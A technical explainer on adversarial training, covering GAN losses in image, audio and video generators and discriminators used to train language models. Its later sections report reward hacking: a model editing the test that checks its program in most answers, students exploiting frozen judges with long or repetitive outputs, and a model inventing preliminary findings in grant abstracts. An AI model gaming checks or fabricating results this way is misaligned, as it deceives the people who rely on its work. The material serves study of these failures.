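A decoder trained only on squared error produces blurry images. If a dark hair could lie on either of two neighbouring pixels, the decoder gets the lowest average error by making both grey. A discriminator can easily classify such grey smears as fake, so an adversarial loss pushes the decoder to draw a sharp hair in one place. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder was trained with such a loss, so diffusion models that use this autoencoder depend on adversarial training even though their own training objective is different.

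Newer systems still use adversarial training and still run into difficulties with it. *Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an existing adversarial method for training the decoder became unstable on images collected from the web. Training had trouble converging with a discriminator that used finer patches, so the developers chose a coarser one. *CrossFlow* (2026) describes a one-step generator that needs no separate decoder but is still trained with a GAN loss.

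Sound generators use the same arrangement. *Stable Audio 3* (Evans, Parker and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder that turns each second of stereo sound, 88,200 numbers, into about 11 vectors of 256 numbers each. At this rate, the longest piece the system can generate, six minutes and 20 seconds, takes about 4,100 vectors. The autoencoder's training losses include one that compares the frequencies in the original and the reconstruction, and an adversarial loss for realism.

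### From fifty steps to eight in Stable Audio 3

Stable Audio 3 generates music and sound effects from text. Its developers trained it in three stages, of which only the last is adversarial.

The training begins with flow matching, a close relative of diffusion. The software mixes a compressed recording $x_0$ with noise, and the model predicts the difference between the noise and the recording:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

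Subtracting $t$ times the prediction from the mixture gives an estimate of the clean recording. If one number in the recording is 2, the noise is −1 and $t$ is 0.5, the mixture is 0.5 and the correct prediction is −3, so the estimate is 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. A real model can't predict this exactly. At the start of generation the input is pure noise, which is compatible with every recording, so the estimate that minimizes the expected squared error is an average of them all. The model therefore takes 50 small steps, and its estimates become more definite as the noise disappears.

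The next stage is a distillation warm-up of 10,000 training steps. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, generates sounds in 15 steps. A second copy, the student, receives one of the teacher's intermediate states and learns to predict the teacher's final result in one step. Because the loss is again squared error, the student's output lacks fine detail.

Adversarial post-training then restores the detail. Evans and colleagues drop the teacher, add noise to real recordings, and train the student to remove it in a single step. The discriminator is another copy of the flow-matching model with a small convolutional network on top. It compares the student's output with the real recording for the same prompt, after the same fresh noise is added to both. The student minimizes the same relativistic loss as R3GAN's generator.

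If the real recording scores 2 and the generated one scores 1, the student's loss is 1.31, and it falls to 0.69 when the two scores are equal. The discriminator also learns to tell matching prompts from shuffled ones, so it has to consider the prompt as well as sound quality. A separate frozen network that compares sound with text gives the student a further reward for following the prompt.

The finished model can generate a piece in one step, but it works better with eight. After each step, the software adds new noise to the estimate, less than before, and the model cleans it again, which lets later steps correct earlier mistakes. These are the results for two minutes of music from the largest model:

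| Version | Steps | Fréchet audio distance (lower is better) | Match with the prompt (higher is better) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation and adversarial training | 50 | 0.116 | 0.355 | 3.90 |
| After both | 1 | 0.273 | 0.331 | 0.28 |
| After both | 8 | 0.101 | 0.393 | 0.81 |

The final model is almost five times as fast as the original and scores better on both measures. Distillation alone would normally limit the student to the teacher's quality, but the adversarial stage compares the student's output with real recordings. Still, the table doesn't separate the effects of the adversarial loss and the warm-up. The quality scores also come from a network of the same type as the one that rewarded the student during training, which may exaggerate the improvement.

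*An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach for Pushing Few-Step ImageNet-256 Generation to FID 1.11* (2026) applies the same sequence to images. Its generator trained for 40,000 steps on a teacher's output, then for 20,000 steps against a discriminator. The generator reached an FID of 1.11, better than the 1.42 its 250-step teacher reached in earlier tests.

### Video in a single pass

Early video GANs worked only on narrow subjects such as talking heads. *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation* (Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) started from a general video diffusion transformer with 8 billion weights. It used a distilled copy as the generator and another copy as the discriminator, which made a GAN of about 16 billion weights, one of the largest ever reported. The GAN produced two seconds of video at 1280 × 720 pixels in one pass, which took two seconds on an H100 GPU,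 not counting the decoder.

The adversarial stage was short, with 350 generator updates on still images and 300 on video. But direct adversarial training of the diffusion model collapsed, so the distillation had to come first. The discriminator also needed the $R_1$ penalty, which requires the gradient of a gradient. FlashAttention and other programs for training large transformers could not compute this, so Lin and colleagues approximated the penalty by adding slight noise to a real video and penalizing the change in the discriminator's score:

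$$\|D(x) - D(x+\text{noise})\|^2$$

Without this term, the discriminator soon separated real from generated samples perfectly, and the generator produced nothing but plates of colour.

Raters compared the one-step videos with those the original model made in 25 steps. They preferred the one-step videos for visual fidelity (detail, colour and realism) by 10.4 percentage points, but preferred the originals for structure, such as correctly formed bodies, by 38.5 points. The one-step videos also followed the prompts less well. Lin and colleagues suspect that one pass through the network is not enough to switch sharply between different kinds of content.

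Later systems have extended the method. *One-Forcing* (2026) describes a successor that generates video piece by piece, fast enough for live streaming. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses adversarial post-training to restore damaged or low-resolution video in one step.

### A GAN built only from transformer blocks

These systems all start from a trained diffusion model. Hyun and colleagues instead trained their transformer GAN, the Generative Adversarial Transformer (GAT), from scratch. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, the largest version reached an FID of 2.18 in one step after 60 epochs (passes through the training images). MeanFlow, a flow model that also generates in one step, had reached 3.43 after 240 epochs. LightningDiT, a diffusion transformer that takes 250 steps, had reached 1.35.

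Two problems appeared when they enlarged the networks. The early blocks of the generator did almost nothing, and removing one of them hardly changed the picture. An ordinary GAN rewards only the final image, so the last few blocks can learn to do all the work. Hyun and colleagues therefore took an output $\hat{x}$ from four evenly spaced depths and added noise to it before passing it to the discriminator:

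$$\alpha\,\hat{x} + \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha = 0.125,\ 0.25,\ 0.5,\ 1$$

The earliest output gets the most noise and the final one gets none. The discriminator compares each output with real images that contain the same amount of noise. Only the rough layout of a picture survives heavy noise, so the early blocks learn layout and the later ones add detail.

The other problem was divergence, which the lower learning rates for wider networks prevented. The reason is clearest in a layer with a single output $w \cdot x$, where $x$ has $C$ numbers. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the output is $g$ and the learning rate is $\eta$, one training step changes the weights by $-\eta g x$. The output for the same input then changes by

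$$-\eta g\,\|x\|^2 \approx -\eta g C$$

because normalization keeps the typical size of each number near 1. At the same learning rate, a network twice as wide therefore changes its output about twice as much per step, and GANs are very sensitive to such changes. The smallest GAT has a width of 384 and a rate of 0.0004, and the next has a width of 768 and a rate of 0.0002. When the wider network trained at the smaller one's rate, its FID, calculated from only 5,000 images, was 56.7 instead of 15.6.

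With both fixes, larger models did better throughout training. In a power law fitted to the four model sizes, FID is proportional to $C^{-0.456}$, where $C$ here is the training compute, so halving the FID takes about 4.6 times the compute. Four points are not many, but BigGAN did not scale as predictably. GAT also generates an image about 200 times as fast as DiT, in 0.08 seconds instead of 15 on an older GPU.

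The GAN does, however, rely on two pretrained models. It works in the compressed space of Stable Diffusion's frozen autoencoder, and its discriminator learns to match the features of DINOv2, an image model. After ten epochs, the smallest GAT had an FID of 30.1 with these features and 51.4 without them, again calculated from 5,000 images. Training without them for 20 epochs lowered the FID only to 39.0, so adding the features helped more than doubling the training. Part of GAT's lead over MeanFlow may therefore come from DINOv2 rather than the adversarial loss.

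Other one-step models have since overtaken it. *Improved Mean Flows* (2025) presents a stronger MeanFlow, whose largest version reached 1.72. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2026) then introduced the Cross-scale Aligned Transformer (CAT), a GAN that reached 1.56, in *Cross-scale Aligned Supervision for Training GANs*. In the same month, *One-Step Generative Modeling via Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) reported 1.29. GANs are competitive again on this test, but they no longer clearly lead even among one-step models.

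### The objective or the architecture

SAGAN and GAT show that self-attention and adversarial training work well together. They also raise the question of whether GANs scaled badly because of their objective or because most of them used convolutional networks.

Some of the best evidence that the architecture was at fault comes from *ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026). It turned SDXL, a text-to-image diffusion model, into a one-step generator using only an adversarial loss, and varied the trainable part of the discriminator. A convolutional design gave an FID of 19.0 (lower is better), and a larger one gave 21.5. A transformer about the size of the larger design gave 14.5, but only with strict limits on how sharply its output could change with its input. An ordinary transformer collapsed. The dot products in softmax attention can grow without limit as their inputs grow, so a small change in the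 picture can cause a very large change in the discriminator's score. *ROAD* avoided this by scaling queries and keys to a fixed length and capping the scores. With further changes, the one-step model reached 11.0 and outscored the original many-step model.

CAT also suggests that some of the instability came from the networks' design. In GAT-style generators with outputs at several resolutions, Hyun and colleagues found that the early outputs often showed a different picture from the final one, so later blocks had to redraw the image. After they added a loss to keep the outputs consistent, the larger networks trained at the same learning rate as the smaller ones, without the rule GAT had needed.

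Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, attributed more of the instability in GAN training to the objective. A GAN's loss requires the generated images as a whole to match the real ones, but it doesn't specify which random input should produce which image. With two inputs and two images, either pairing is equally good, so the generator can drift between them during training. Lin and colleagues kept the adversarial loss but also encouraged a single fixed pairing, as flow models do, which made training much more stable. They could then train a 112-layer generator without the intermediate outputs that GAT relied on, and it reached an FID of 1.94 in one pass.

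Both explanations seem to be partly right. Better networks removed much of the difficulty, so the poor scaling of older GANs was not inherent to adversarial training. But many of the changes that helped, such as limits on the discriminator's slope, were necessary only because the adversarial objective is unstable. Diffusion transformers don't need those limits because they have no second network to balance.

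The evidence for predictable scaling also comes mostly from ImageNet and from generators with fewer than a billion weights. A version of GAT that Hyun and colleagues trained on captioned photographs had an FID of 7.98, better than earlier GANs but worse than the 5.95 of a small diffusion transformer. Stable Audio 3, ROAD and the much larger video GAN all got most of their abilities from diffusion or flow models, so their success doesn't show that a GAN trained from scratch could reach the same scale.

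## Discriminators in the training of today's language models

Text GANs did worse than likelihood training at teaching a network language. The comparison is different after pre-training, because developers already use reinforcement learning at that stage, often with a second network that scores the model's answers. This setup looks a lot like a GAN.

### Reward models and discriminators

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scoring network is called a reward model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used one to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them by next-token prediction. The contractors then ranked the model's answers, and the team trained the reward model to predict their preferences. Finally, the team used reinforcement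 learning to adjust the language model so that its answers got higher scores from the reward model. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Reward models commonly turn the difference between two scores into a probability:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big)$$

If people prefer long answers to short ones in 70% of comparisons, the best difference in scores is 0.85, because $\sigma(0.85)$ is 0.70. The relativistic GAN loss has the same form, with "real" in place of "preferred". A reward model therefore differs from a discriminator mainly in its labels, which record people's judgments of the answers rather than where each text came from.

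The labels affect what the language model learns. Suppose half of the human-written examples are long and half are short, and people prefer the long ones. A model that only maximizes the reward will always write long answers. A model trained against a good discriminator does best by writing half of each, since the discriminator could detect any other mix. RLHF can therefore take a model beyond its examples, but it can also exaggerate whatever people like. Developers usually limit this exaggeration with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

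The reward model normally stays frozen while the language model trains against it. Ouyang and his co-authors note that one can collect new comparisons and train a new reward model, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning. A discriminator can keep learning throughout, because every new answer is labelled automatically.

RLHF also lacks the zero-sum structure of the original GAN game, in which one network's gain is the other's loss. The reward model's loss measures how badly it predicts people's choices, and it doesn't fall when the language model gets a lower reward. The common $\log D$ version of the GAN isn't zero-sum either, because it gives the generator its own objective.

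### Adversarial imitation learning

The link between GANs and reinforcement learning from examples goes back to *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016), which aimed to train a policy, a network that chooses actions, from recordings of an expert. The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which trains the policy to predict the expert's action in each situation. It is the counterpart of next-token prediction and has the same weakness, exposure bias.

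Ho and Ermon instead trained a discriminator $D(s,a)$ to estimate the probability that action $a$ in situation $s$ came from the policy and not from the expert:

$$\min_\pi \max_D\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}[\log(1-D(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi)$$

The last term rewards randomness in the policy $\pi$, though $\lambda$ was set to zero for all but one task. Training alternates between a gradient step for the discriminator and a policy-gradient step, like SeqGAN's, for the policy. The policy's step includes the cost of later actions, so the policy can learn to avoid a move that causes trouble only several steps later.

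"Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning" tested its method on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid body, the method matched the expert with every amount of data tried, while behavioural cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. On another task, Reacher, behavioural cloning needed less data than the new method.

The analogy with language models is imperfect. These policies had only a few recordings of about 50 steps each, so cloning had little data to learn from, whereas a language model has an enormous amount of text. Both networks started with random weights, and the method needed about as much practice in the simulator as ordinary reinforcement learning. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to reduce this practice, and adversarial methods for language models now do the equivalent. RLHF is less similar, since its reward model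 learns which answers people prefer rather than how to recognize an expert.

### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Distillation of language models usually trains a small student model on the output of a larger teacher. If the teacher is available only through a paid service, the student's developers get its text but not its probabilities. They normally fine-tune the student on that text by next-token prediction. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), a method developed at Microsoft Research that adds a discriminator to compare the student's answers with the teacher's.

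The discriminator is a copy of the student with an extra layer that gives the whole answer a score. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y_t$, the game is

$$\max_G \min_D \; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log \sigma\big(D(y_t) - D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

This is a relativistic loss like R3GAN's, with the teacher's answers in place of real data.

As in SeqGAN, the discriminator's score $D(G(x))$ serves as a reward. The student writes eight answers to each prompt, and the training method, GRPO, compares each reward with the others in the group:

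$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

For example, if four answers score 1, 2, 3 and 6, their values of $A$ are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Training makes the last answer more likely and the first two less likely. Adding 10 to every score would not change these values, so only the differences between scores within a group matter.

Both networks go through a warm-up before adversarial training. The student trains on the teacher's answers by next-token prediction for one pass through the data, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Adversarial training then runs for two passes. Both warm-ups improved the student's score on the main test. A student with 7 billion weights scored 50.8 with both, 49.7 without its own warm-up, and 49.0 without the discriminator's, slightly below the 49.2 from ordinary distillation.

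Chi and colleagues used 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with GPT-5-Chat as the teacher. GPT-4o graded the answers to 500 other prompts. These are the results for students from the Qwen2.5 family:

| Student's size | Before distillation | Ordinary distillation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
| 7 billion weights | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| 14 billion weights | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

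The teacher scored 51.7. On three sets of questions from other sources, ordinary distillation lowered the largest student's average score from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0.

### Grades from another model

The largest student's lead of 0.4 over its teacher is suspicious, because GAD rewards a student for being indistinguishable from the teacher, which is not an obvious way to surpass it. The lead may be noise, or it may reflect how GPT-4o scores responses.

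In this evaluation, GPT-4o wrote the reference answers and graded the students against them. Its grades also helped determine which saved version of each student the researchers reported. The grading criteria included "level of detail" as well as accuracy and helpfulness. The GAD student's answers were longer, averaging 439 tokens on the main test, compared with 319 after ordinary distillation and 329 for the teacher. The GAD student could have gained some of these points simply by writing more.

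In almost all comparisons, human raters also preferred GAD's answers more than half the time and the alternative's less than 30% of the time. The improvement is therefore probably real, but people may like longer answers too, so a comparison at equal length would be more convincing.

Model graders are even less reliable when a system trains on their judgements. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, trained a model to write stories that another language model would prefer to human ones. More than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. The researchers used a different, stronger model for the final evaluation, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it if the two models favour similar stories.

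### Frozen and co-trained judges

The best reason to keep training the discriminator is that models learn to exploit a frozen one. Chi and colleagues trained a discriminator on a fixed student's answers, froze it, and then used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was getting high scores with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. This is called reward hacking, where the score rises but the answers don't improve. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student instead, they found no sign of reward hacking over thousands of steps.

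In *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone*, Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write abstracts of research papers, using Claude Haiku 4.5 with frozen weights as the judge. Haiku was shown each generated abstract next to a real one and had to pick the real one, with a hint that the real ones were biomedical. The reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a co-trained judge, the model wrote almost only biomedical abstracts, but their topics were about as varied as at the start. Unlike the co-trained judge, Haiku had never trained on the real abstracts, so freezing may not explain the whole difference.

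A discriminator trained alongside a language model can learn to penalize a trick the model overuses, because the overuse makes the trick a sign of generated text. Damani and colleagues showed this on a task where the model could cheat by editing the test that checked its program. When the test result was the only reward, the model ended up cheating in more than 96% of its answers. When they multiplied the test result by a discriminator's score, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. The discriminator could penalize cheating because only 10% of the example answers included it. If most of them had, cheating would have done little to distinguish the model's answers from the examples.

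The judge can also lose the ability to detect old tricks, which lets the two networks cycle through the same strategies, as GANs for images do. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, therefore mixed past answers into the judge's training. Without this, accuracy on mathematics problems fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with ordinary fine-tuning (35.7%).

Freezing the discriminator does less harm when the reward also depends on correct answers. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 7 billion weights on mathematics, using a smaller model to judge its reasoning in short pieces. Accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems was 56.3% with a reward for correct answers alone, 58.6% with a frozen judge added, and 61.3% with a judge trained alongside the model. This judge was only partly a GAN discriminator, because training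 also rewarded it when its verdicts matched whether the final answer was correct.

### Reasoning from example answers

Language models can calculate the probability of a text, which is why Alvarez-Melis and colleagues considered GANs overkill for language. That argument gets weaker when a model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is then a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could have led to it:

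$$\pi(a \mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a, z \mid q)$$

Cai and colleagues point out that maximum likelihood is impractical when the examples contain only answers, because it requires summing over every possible chain of reasoning. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{448}$ possible chains of just 100 tokens. An adversarial method doesn't need this sum. Instead, the model writes its reasoning and an answer, the judge compares the answer with the example, and the reward makes successful reasoning more likely.

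Cai and colleagues used one model as both generator and judge. The judge sees two answers and has to pick the expert's, but it can also declare a tie, which gives both sides a partial reward. Bou and colleagues used a separate judge, sometimes much larger than the generator, and made its estimated probability that an answer was real the only reward. Neither judge could check the answers with software. The table gives accuracy in percent, with a checkable reward for comparison:

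| Task | Fine-tuning on the answers | Adversarial reward only | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching 24 with four numbers (Cai) | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| Mathematics problems (Cai) | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
| Multiplying four-digit numbers (Bou) | 0.5 | 94.9 | 93.8 |
| Reaching a target number in code (Bou) | 44.9 | 87.8 | 85.8 |
| Finding the formula of a molecule (Bou) | 94.5 | 81.6 | 67.9 |

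The adversarial reward did surprisingly well. One likely reason is that it can give partial credit. If every answer in a group is wrong, a reward for correct answers gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from that group. A judge may still rate a nearly correct product higher than an absurd one.

The comparison with fine-tuning is less impressive than it looks, because the fine-tuned models learned to give the answer without reasoning, which is hard to do when multiplying four-digit numbers. Fine-tuning was clearly best on molecular formulas, where reasoning apparently matters less. Bou and colleagues also trained the adversarial models for longer than the models with a checkable reward, so the small leads in multiplication and code don't show that the adversarial reward is better.

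Other results were less encouraging. When Damani and colleagues trained a model to repair faulty programs with a discriminator as the only reward, its accuracy did not improve. Combining the discriminator with a test of the program raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, and the model made small edits like those of human programmers. The discriminator's size may explain part of the disagreement between experiments. Damani and colleagues started theirs as a copy of the generator, and Bou and colleagues found that small discriminators often stopped helping. On the coding task, accuracy was 71.8% with a discriminator of 1.7 billion weights and 87.8% with one of 32 billion. But a larger discriminator made GAD slightly worse, so size alone does not explain the disagreement. It may also be harder to tell whether a program works than whether a number looks right.

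A discriminator can use any difference between the two sources to tell them apart, and the easiest difference to use is often style. When Damani and colleagues gave theirs complete stories, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the generated stories fluctuated during training. Giving it summaries of plot, style and tone made training more stable. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead labels the model's own reasoning as good if it leads to the expert's answer, and adds corrupted expert reasoning as bad examples, so that style no longer predicts the label.

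Text can also look real without being true. Bou and colleagues trained a model to write abstracts for medical research grants from the title alone. Biomedical researchers who saw a real and a generated abstract together picked the wrong one as generated 55% of the time, no better than guessing. Five language models made the same mistake only 35% of the time. The generated abstracts had become more coherent, but they also cited preliminary findings, which the model must have invented because it was given only a title. The training rewarded this because real abstracts contain such findings.

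### One model against itself

Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, used a single model with 3 billion weights as both generator and discriminator. The model reads four training examples, writes a new question with its answer, and then rates real and generated examples by the probability it gives to the word "Real" rather than "Fake". Training alternates between improving the generation and the rating. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose from 68.0% to 72.7%, compared with 68.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy reached 53.0% on science questions and 75.1% on programming problems, compared with 51.4% and 71.6% for ordinary fine-tuning. The margins of error are between 1 and 2 points, so only the gain in mathematics is clear.

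According to the paper's theory, training ends when the model can no longer tell its own examples from real ones. In practice, the model got better at telling them apart. At the start, it rated nearly everything as real. After one round, it gave real examples an average probability of being real above 0.9, and its own examples less than 0.2. The generator could still learn, because some generated examples scored higher than others, but the game was far from the solution in the proof. A version that never trained the discriminating role still reached 70.6% in mathematics, so part of the gain doesn't depend on a two-sided game.

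### Pre-trained players and production models

In all six of these systems, the generator and the judge both started as transformers that had already learned language by next-token prediction. This removes the main obstacle that ScratchGAN faced. The generator produces sensible answers from the beginning, so the judge has something useful to compare, and the judge can already detect more than bad grammar. These results therefore support using adversarial training to refine a language model, but they don't suggest that it could replace likelihood in pre-training.

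None of the six papers reports that a company trained a leading production model this way. Their generators were open models with at most 32 billion weights. The leading laboratories have shown some interest. In *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) tested a related method at Google DeepMind and found that it kept more variety in the output than ordinary fine-tuning. This was a research result, but companies disclose too little about their training for outsiders to rule out that they use discriminators.

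Adversarial rewards have practical drawbacks. A co-trained judge takes extra memory and compute, and the grant-writing model, with 32 billion weights, needed a judge with 235 billion. The writing model's success at fooling other models also rose and fell during training. Where software can check an answer, a fixed check takes less memory and compute and doesn't need balancing against the generator. Adversarial rewards are more attractive for work such as scientific writing, where it is easier to collect good examples than to build a reliable test. But in such work it is also hardest to tell whether the model has improved or has only become more convincing.
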